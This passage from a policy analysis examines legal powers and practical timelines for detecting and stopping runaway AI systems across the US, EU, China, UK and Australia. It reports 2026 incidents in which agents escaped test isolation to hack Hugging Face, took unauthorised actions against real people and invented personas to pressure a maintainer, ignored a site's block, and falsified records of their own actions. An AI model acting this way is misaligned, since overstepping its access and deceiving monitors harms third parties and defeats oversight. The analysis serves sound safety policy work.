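| Routing orders | Yes | Only with a backup that works without AI | No |
| Detecting and identifying launches | Yes | Only with independent sensors, separate programs and access to raw data | No |
| Drafting courses of action in a crisis | Yes, for a commander to choose from | Only with AI content labelled and evidence attached | No |
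| Predicting an attack or an enemy's reaction | Yes, as one input | In exercises, but not as a basis for action | No |
| Selecting targets during fighting | Yes, with an officer's approval | Only where officers have time to check each target | No |
| Deciding to launch nuclear weapons | No | No, including "dead hand" systems | No |

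## Who has the authority to stop an AI system

An emergency plan that ends with a minister ordering a shutdown works only if the minister has the legal power to give that order. No US federal law gives anyone such a power over AI specifically. Officials can sometimes adapt older laws, and a bill before Congress would create a power specific to AI. The largest AI companies have made voluntary promises, but the government can't enforce them.

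The closest thing to a shutdown order so far came from the Commerce Department. In June 2026, it issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so they can keep a model away from customers. They would do little about an agent misbehaving on its developer's own computers, because nothing is being exported.

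Other federal measures are voluntary. An executive order asks companies to give government agencies and selected private partners access to certain frontier models for 30 days before release, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The National Security Agency (NSA) defines which models qualify. A company could still release a model even if the testers found something alarming. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

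### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop their own AI systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Anadolu Agency notes that it would not give the government its own shutdown button or direct access to companies' servers.

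The bill covers AI systems developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such systems, offer them to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates. Companies that offer the systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

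Four kinds of event would count as a "covered incident", provided they happen outside red-teaming (adversarial testing) or other structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
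- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, altering safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own model weights.

Of the bill's triggers, only the one for deaths and damage requires any harm. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes the bill as aimed at systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the loss-of-control trigger is much wider. Read literally, it might include the unwanted purchase by OpenAI's Operator. The Secretary could ignore an incident like that, but the company would still have to report it within 15 days, and many trivial reports could hide a serious one.

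To issue an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident "has occurred". The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and could require a company to stop the system from processing requests, cut off some or all users, or shut the system down. Homeland Security would also consider requiring companies to build less drastic controls, such as slowing the system, limiting its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Companies would use these controls when there was evidence of a credible risk. The government could issue orders only after an incident, although concealment would count as one.

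A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify this, and the Secretary would report to Congress. The company would have to comply "as soon as practicable", with no deadline in hours, and the order would have no expiry date.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

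Penalties could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, 25 days at the higher rate would equal a year's revenue from the technology. A much larger company could afford to hold out longer, but the Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could take the company to court.

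### Whether it would have covered the Hugging Face attack

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But the attack began during an internal evaluation, and the bill excludes structured testing. Anadolu Agency concluded that the attack would not necessarily have triggered the bill's emergency powers.

The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended once the agents reached another company's systems. OpenAI could answer that the whole episode was "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define. The government's reading fits the bill's purpose better, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test. But a company that wanted to delay could still make a reasonable argument to the appeals court.

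If the exclusion did not apply, the attack would probably meet the loss-of-control trigger. It would not meet the trigger for deaths and damage, because it caused little economic damage.

The other difficulty is that one of the two models involved was still in internal testing. The definition of covered technology depends on computing costs, so an unreleased model can meet it. But the company must also offer "such technology" to others and have earned $500 million from it. If "such technology" means the particular model, the bill excludes unreleased models, but it also excludes any model released this year, because the company earned nothing from it last year. Lieu and Moran are very unlikely to have wanted that. The phrase more plausibly means the company's covered technology in general. OpenAI would then qualify through the models it already sells, and an order could also cover the unreleased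 one.

The bill would still not cover a company that sold no AI and kept a powerful system for its own use. Homeland Security could fix that, because the bill requires the department to update the definitions of covered company and covered technology by rule, first within 90 days and then every year. The bill does not require updates to the definition of a covered incident, which contains the testing exclusion. Congress should specify that the exclusion ends when a system affects anyone outside the test.

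### The sponsors' case and Thierer's objections

Rep. Ted Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needs clear authority to shut down models that go wrong. In an August interview published by his office (2026), he said continuing hacks by AI agents had made a bill granting that authority urgent, and described it as a narrow measure that would not dictate how companies build models. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Republican Rep. Brett Guthrie, who opposes a pause because China wouldn't join it, also wants developers to have a kill switch. Lawmakers who oppose slowing AI development can therefore still support a way to shut systems down.

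Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is the bill's most detailed critic. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The bill does little to resolve this problem, since a company has 15 days to report an incident and the Secretary must then consult two other officials. The duty to maintain a shutdown capability is more useful in an emergency because a company can use it without waiting for the government.

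Thierer also fears abuse. He thinks a government-mandated switch for any communications technology is dangerous and raises free-speech concerns. Reason notes that similar worries helped to defeat an "internet kill switch" proposed in 2010. The bill includes some protections, such as proportionality, the report to Congress and judicial review. But it would also require companies to be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a legal violation or even a breach of the terms of service, and an emergency order could include such a suspension. After an incident, an official could try to use an order to cut off particular users, and the company would first have to appeal to that same official. Limiting suspensions to accounts connected with the incident and giving each order an expiry date would answer much of this objection.

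Thierer's argument about competition is less convincing. He compares the bill with US drone rules, which he says held back the commercial drone industry through years of approvals while China took the lead. But the bill requires no approval before release, and its thresholds exclude small companies. He also says that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. The thresholds don't depend on nationality, so a Chinese company with enough revenue could meet them, although Homeland Security would struggle to enforce an order against a company with no US presence.

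His remaining worry is that companies will treat the legal minimum as a "false baseline of safety" and do no more. Nothing in the bill prevents that. It doesn't require companies to look for incidents, and the 15 days begin only when a company becomes aware of one. Bill Gates similarly said a kill switch was "not enough" and called for continuous automated monitoring, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*. In the same article, Republican senator John Kennedy says the companies that own the models should control the switch, not any government. Under the bill, companies would operate the switch but couldn't refuse an order to use it.

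### The bill's prospects

On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. If that fails, he will have to reintroduce it, but in better circumstances, because his party won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) and House Democrats have elected him caucus chair. The president would still have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override a veto.

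Other bills are competing for the same time in Congress. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting. In November, Trahan circulated an outline that would instead keep stricter state laws. Lieu, who would reject a federal limit on how strict state laws can be, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

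The Sanders-Casar bills are also in committee. The pause in the House version would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. During the pause, nobody could train or modify such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. This power would be far broader than Lieu's because it would not require an incident to trigger it.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord, which President Trump and leading AI companies signed in late September, is a pledge that Trump called "morally binding". The signatories promised to set up strong internal controls and teams to run them, to work with independent auditors, and to create an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz). *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, adds that the Accord neither requires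 companies to notify regulators of safety problems nor sets deadlines for reporting them.

The accord now has dates for some other steps. On 3 December, administration officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls, all by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for the controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

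These steps could help a company notice a misbehaving system and voluntarily stop it sooner. But if the company's board ignored an auditor's warning, the Accord would give the government no power to intervene.

### The Super Intelligence Force and incident reports

The Super Intelligence Force is an advisory task force, and Delo notes that it is not a regulator. Its name comes from the administration's term for AI in official documents, "super intelligence", or SI. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it. Kupor is a vice chair, along with Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

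Trump announced the task force on 4 October, and it adopted its charter on 15 October. The charter reportedly asks for a report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. It also proposes examining whether the law should require companies to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times. MeriTalk counts the task force's 120 days from the announcement, so the deadline would be about 1 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from the charter's adoption, which would move the deadline to 12 February.

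The task force's first practical job was incident reporting. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August. The task force responded that companies must immediately disclose incidents and repair any harm (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force then put Michael in charge of designing a reporting process. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but Delo points out that no federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. Clayton has cited the visa case as a reason to consider making reports mandatory.

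*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published by NIST, NSA and CISA on 16 October, is the most detailed federal document so far. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test agents, including building mechanisms to terminate an agent's activity quickly, running drills, verifying containment before restarting, and notifying the government. Under Lieu's bill, Homeland Security would issue orders through CISA, the cybersecurity agency.

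The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls its operator has set. It can happen during development, evaluation or use, whether or not it affects anyone outside. The Hugging Face attack would count, as would an escape that harmed nobody. The agencies also define near-misses, which can expose a weakness before it causes an incident. This definition of an incident is much better for reporting than the one in the Kill Switch Act, because it covers tests but excludes trivial errors by requiring "significant" actions. Congress could use it for reports and keep a narrower trigger for shutdown orders.

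At a task force meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force also discussed how to get banks, energy suppliers and other critical services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Accounts differ on who would get legal relief. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes leniency for companies whose defences AI overwhelms. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes limiting liability for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report.

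Protecting a hospital that reports an attack has few drawbacks, but extending that protection to the developer whose agent attacked it would weaken the liability laws that Kupor wants companies to take seriously. A compromise would be to bar prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence while leaving the developer liable for the damage.

On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own AI task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. As of 30 November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

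### How the powers compare

The table sets these American measures beside the main ones elsewhere.

| Measure and status | Who may order what | Against whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls (law) | The Commerce Department may restrict who receives a model | Suppliers of controlled technology | When Commerce issues the controls |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | Homeland Security could order steps up to a full shutdown | Companies above the cost and revenue thresholds | After an incident, "as soon as practicable"; reports within 15 days |
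| White House Accord (US pledge) | Nobody may order anything | Companies that signed | Minimum controls by 31 January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 (law) | No shutdown order; companies must report | Frontier developers | 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, otherwise 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act (law, in effect from 1 January 2027) | No shutdown order; companies must report | Large AI developers | 72 hours |
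| EU AI Act (law) | The European Commission may have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Providers of general-purpose models | No fixed time for an order; reports within two days in the gravest cases |
| China's generative AI rules (law) | Regulators may suspend a service | Providers of public AI services | In serious cases, or when a provider refuses to correct a violation |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act (law) | Ministers may make emergency regulations | Potentially any company in the UK | At once, but Parliament must approve within seven days |
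| Australia's crisis framework (policy) | No order specific to AI | Owners of critical infrastructure, under a separate law | No timetable specific to AI |

### American states and the European Union

Unlike federal law, California and New York laws require AI developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53 has also required large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks since January 2026 (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). It gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

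A short reporting deadline doesn't help if the incident falls below the reporting threshold. California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The law therefore didn't cover one of the clearest warnings of the year. States can also use their purchasing power. Oregon's governor has ordered officials to consider a kill switch for certain systems the state buys.

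The European Union comes closest to having a shutdown power in force. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

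However, the Act mainly regulates products on the market. Withdrawing a model from sale has little effect if it was never released, so the EU has much the same difficulty with unreleased models as Lieu's bill does. The EU also can't easily recall an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The EU's rules on reporting are stronger. The Code of Practice gives companies two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show by other means that it meets the Act's binding duties. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack. GovAI criticizes the EU for not requiring an independent investigation after an incident, so officials may have to rely on the company's explanation of what went wrong.

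### China

Chinese regulators have wide powers over technology companies. Providers of many public-facing AI services must register their models and pass a security assessment before release, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Guidelines from September 2025 sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They also recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. But Zhang and colleagues explain that existing requirements mostly cover harmful content and ordinary security problems, and address catastrophic risk much less.

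Authority is also scattered. Delo lists the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries and the state planning commission among the bodies that share oversight. Some agencies lack technical skill, and many of the best experts work in research institutes that can't demand a company's internal logs or force it to change a model. The government has sent officials into Chinese AI companies to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. An order to stop would probably meet less legal resistance in China than in the United States, but officials might not know when to give it.

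### Britain and Australia

British ministers would have to fall back on general emergency law. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which can include disruption to energy, communications or health services. They can do so only if the need is urgent, existing law is too slow or too weak, and the measures are proportionate. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most.

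Unlike Lieu's bill, the Act covers an emergency that is about to occur. But it is untested as a way to stop an AI system, and ministers did not use it even during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Act might not cover a system that had copied itself but not yet threatened any services. The UK has an advantage in expertise. Its AI Security Institute has a budget of almost $90 million, according to Delo, against $15 million for CAISSI, the US government's main AI testing centre. The Institute can advise a minister that a model is dangerous but can't order the developer to stop it.

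Australia has promised to handle AI incidents through its existing crisis framework, which doesn't list AI as a hazard. In Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors expect officials to fall back on the arrangements for cyberattacks. Those define an incident as something that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. Grundy and Sadler argue that a model that evades its operator and copies itself doesn't fit this definition, because the harm comes from its own behaviour rather than from a compromised system. They may overstate the gap, since a model that copied itself onto someone else's servers without permission would compromise those servers. Their argument would hold if the model stayed on computers its developer had lawfully rented.

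Grundy and Sadler also want the Australian government to review its critical-infrastructure law, which doesn't treat the computing behind frontier AI as a distinct source of risk. The review would ensure that the law's emergency provisions cover large computing providers. Many of the likely cases involve companies and data centres abroad, so they ask for direct lines to other governments, especially the United States. If the system were running there, Australian officials would have to ask the US government to shut it down, and Congress has not yet created a power to do that.

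## Whether a runaway system could be detected and stopped in time

An emergency plan prevents harm only if responders notice a runaway system, decide what to do and stop it before the damage becomes permanent. If noticing takes time D, deciding takes V, stopping takes S, and the damage becomes permanent after time T, the plan works when D + V + S is less than T. Nobody knows T for a catastrophe. Planners also had to guess the delays until three incidents in the summer of 2026 provided real figures.

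### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack computer systems. It had tried to isolate the tests from the internet and had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. Agents running the models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for anything that would help them pass the tests. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models autonomously compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish.

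OpenAI let two investigators from the AI testing organisation METR and one from the safety research group Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

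OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an improvised message board in the same series of tests, but the staff on call advised them there was no need to stop. On 5 July, after an internal service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders of incident response had not yet understood that the agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered.

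The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. They later went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds.

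Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had detected the intrusion that week with AI-assisted monitoring, removed the intruder and reported the incident to law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible. It also said it had improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend alerts had been slower.

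OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned new activity on its systems. Between that alert and 17:37, when responders began stopping the test runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. This fits an earlier iTnews report, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, in which people familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI.

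It is still unclear what ended the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that activity declined after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but they don't know why so many ended then. Hugging Face's response probably stopped the rest. OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack, so its ending is poor evidence that OpenAI could have stopped it.

The investigators' remit did not cover how OpenAI detected or responded to the incident, so the details of who saw which warning come from OpenAI. They are believable because they reflect badly on the company. A bipartisan letter of 31 July, posted by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), had already complained that OpenAI "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time".

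### The UK institute's 122 test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem a few weeks later and handled it much faster. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity, so the agents did not need to escape from anything.

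In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, across nine runs, or about one in five of its 43 attempts. The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so the total overstates the number of separate incidents.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. Scientific American also reports that the institute found no evidence of harm to anyone.

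The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff started reviewing the agent's work within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

That hour shows people can contain a misbehaving agent quickly, at least when the organisation running it also controls the machines it works from and employs the security staff. The institute could stop everything without asking a cloud company or a minister, and presumably no hospital depended on the test. But AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise in real time, and that in several cases alert people, rather than technical barriers, narrowly stopped the attempt.

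### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching Australian medical spending accessed non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal held aggregated figures rather than patients' medical histories. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" when the site blocked it. The agent also wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, and investigators were examining whether it had reached three other government systems.

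Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the activity at the time. OpenAI found it in mid-August, when the Hugging Face attack prompted the company to review older training and test records. On 10 September, OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies mainly on the Guardian's reporting, staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

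Australia learned of the access 84 days after it happened. OpenAI did not know about it for roughly the first 58 days, then took about 26 more to send the email. The company said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. After the email arrived, the Australian government took another 12 days to ask OpenAI a question.

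Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had also failed to disclose that a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year. The company confirmed the hijacking only after Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. OpenAI has since filed an incident report with EU regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026).

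### Comparing the delays

| | Hugging Face | UK test runs | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it began | 8 July (renewed internet access); 11 July (first internal data from Hugging Face) | 25 July | 18 June |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, in the week of 13 July | The institute's security team | OpenAI, in a later review |
| When the operator knew | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | 28 July | Mid-August |
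| When the government knew | By 16 July, but not whose agents they were | 28 July, since the institute is a government body | Email sent 10 September, read 11 September |
| When it stopped | Attack faded on 12–13 July; OpenAI began ending later runs on 19 July | 28 July, within an hour of the alert | Before OpenAI found it |

Detection caused most of the delay. OpenAI's alert came eight days and seven hours after its agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face, and responders began ending runs five and a half hours after the alert. The UK institute took up to three days to notice the activity and an hour to stop it. A law that let ministers order a shutdown in ten minutes would have saved almost no time in these cases, because ministers would not have known that a shutdown was needed.

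The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over 13 hours, which gives a rough value of T for an attack on one company. OpenAI took about 15 times as long to notice. If someone had raised the alarm in the first few hours, a response as quick as the institute's would have been well within the limit.

However, OpenAI's staff had detected part of the problem on 27 June, two weeks before their agents obtained the data, and decided to let the test continue. A written rule might have changed that decision, for example one requiring staff to stop any test in which agents set up an unauthorised way of communicating, but better sensors would not have. OpenAI is now writing such rules, which will link the response to the severity of the behaviour and specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and notify the people affected. This supports Somani and colleagues' advice that developers write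 clear escalation protocols, although OpenAI is doing so only after an attack.

OpenAI also says the guardrails it uses in its commercial products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. If so, agents in ordinary use might have triggered an alert much sooner, and the eight-day delay reflects how poorly the company monitored its own tests. The METR and Redwood investigators' remit did not include confirming OpenAI's claims.

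Wijk and colleagues did find a reason for caution about monitoring in general. Agents at OpenAI researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated contained some false entries, all small. The investigators also had more than a thousand very long records to read, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. An emergency plan can require a person to check the original logs before a shutdown, but in a case this large, one person could check only a sample.

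### If the system runs on many machines

OpenAI and the UK institute could stop their agents because they controlled the computers the agents ran on, even though the institute was testing other companies' models. The agents accessed other people's systems, but ending the runs stopped the commands they were sending there.

By 23 July, OpenAI's teams reported that they had shut down all work using the research model mainly responsible for the attack and closely related models. They then found another, little-used version and shut it down six days later, on 29 July. This delay occurred even though OpenAI was searching its own computers with its staff's cooperation.

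Ending a run also doesn't necessarily end its effects, because later agents can use what earlier ones left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service. In the UK tests, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and reused. Responders therefore need to remove what a run created before they start another.

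The search would be much harder if a system had copied itself onto computers around the world. None of the three incidents involved this. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 1,000 copies and responders have a 99.9 percent chance of finding each one. The chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A surviving copy would still need money and suitable hardware to spread again. Frontier models run on expensive specialised chips, so there may be far fewer than 1,000 places to look, and governments that track large computing centres would know where many of them are.

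### If the developer can't switch it off

If someone steals a model's weights or downloads an open model, the developer may have no way to stop the model. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it did not know whether the attacker was using a company's hosted model or an open model on private computers. The model turned out to be OpenAI's. If it had been an open model, responders would have had to find the machines and persuade each hosting company to act.

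Every extra organisation adds delay. In the Medicare case, both sides wanted to cooperate, nobody disputed the facts and no emergency was still in progress, but the recipient took 12 days to reply with a question. A small hosting company abroad might reasonably suspect fraud if it received an urgent request at night from a government it had never dealt with.

The uninvolved company may also have to do much of the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company switched to an open model on its own computers, which helped it do in hours what would usually take days. A government could arrange verified access to commercial models for emergency responders in advance, so that safety filters don't delay them in the first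 hours.

### What the last-resort measures would cost

As responders move up Gruetzemacher's scale of measures, more of the burden falls on people who have nothing to do with the AI system.

Isolating a company's own systems causes the least disruption. In July, OpenAI blocked outgoing network traffic from its research computers, rebuilt the cluster that its agents had compromised, and stopped all training and use of the research model. OpenAI itself lost research time. If the model had been on sale, customers would have lost access to it too, including any hospital or bank that relied on it.

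Shutting down part of a cloud provider's network could stop copies of the AI system running on rented machines there, along with the operations of every other business using that part of the network. It would not stop copies at a second provider, and responders might not know that a second provider was involved. Closing individual accounts would do less damage, but responders would have to identify the right accounts.

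A national or global internet shutdown would slow a runaway system's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate, but copies already running on local machines could continue. Payments, medical records and emergency communications would fail in many places, and responders would lose their means of sharing evidence and fixes. OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered they were investigating the same incident only by contacting each other and comparing stolen credentials, which would have been much harder with the network down.

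A regional blackout could kill people who depend on medical equipment before it stopped a runaway AI system, because large data centres usually have backup generators and many homes and small clinics don't. Responders who knew which data centre was running the system would do better to cut its grid supply and shut down its generators than to black out the region.

Using other AI systems against a runaway one is often much cheaper when they only do analysis, as Hugging Face found. Sending an AI system into other people's computers to hunt for copies would be far riskier, because it would be doing much the same thing as the agents it was chasing, and responders would need a reliable way to stop it too.

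Responders would therefore use the most drastic measures after detecting a system late, when they are least likely to catch every copy. The lower the chance of success, the more evidence a leader should demand before ordering a shutdown. In the earlier example, a shutdown with an even chance of working was worth ordering once the threat was more than 2 percent likely. If copies elsewhere reduce the chance of success to one in 20, the threshold rises to 20 percent. Earlier detection would do more good than a more powerful switch, since it would let responders use less drastic measures while those still work.

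### What exercises could measure

Governments can learn how long these steps take before an emergency happens. Tabletop exercises like the two run by the Institute for Security and Technology can show whether officials agree on who is in charge, but the organisers usually give participants the warning, so the exercises skip the stage that took longest in 2026.

In a live drill, a company could run a harmless imitation of a runaway agent on its systems without telling its security team, then record when someone noticed it, when someone decided to stop it and when it stopped. The organisers could hide an extra copy to see whether the team declared the incident over too soon. A simpler test for governments would be to send a realistic notice to an agency's public inbox on a Saturday and time how long it takes to reach someone who can act on it.

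Such drills would take staff time and might occasionally interrupt a service. They can't safely test the most drastic measures, since no government would cut off a city's power for a drill. But officials could at least check whether hospitals can work without their networks for an hour, and whether they have the correct contact details for cloud companies.

### What would change people's minds

Planners would have good reason to lose confidence in emergency response if a well-prepared response failed, for example if a monitor raised the alarm within an hour, an official with clear authority ordered a shutdown and every provider cooperated, but a copy was still running elsewhere a month later. The 2026 cases were different because most of the delay came from fixable problems, such as missing monitors, a decision to let a test continue and an email sent to the wrong place. Planners should also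 worry if repeated tests show that newer models' ability to hide from monitors is improving faster than the monitors are.

Advocates of prevention would need evidence that detection keeps up as models become more capable, and successes against weak models don't show this. Even if responders contain 30 out of 30 incidents, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, which is far too high for an irreversible disaster. Adversarial tests would be more persuasive if experts helped each new model evade its monitors and an independent team still caught it within hours.

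One of the Hugging Face investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The fear that no further warning will come will look less justified if more capable models keep causing small, visible incidents that people contain. A long period without incidents could mean either that the models had become safer or that they had become better at avoiding detection.

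Sceptics can point out that the Hugging Face and UK incidents happened in tests with protections switched off. Many of the agents at OpenAI had also been given impossible tasks by mistake, and some of the UK tasks were misconfigured. This weakens the evidence, although AISI found that agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. It has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

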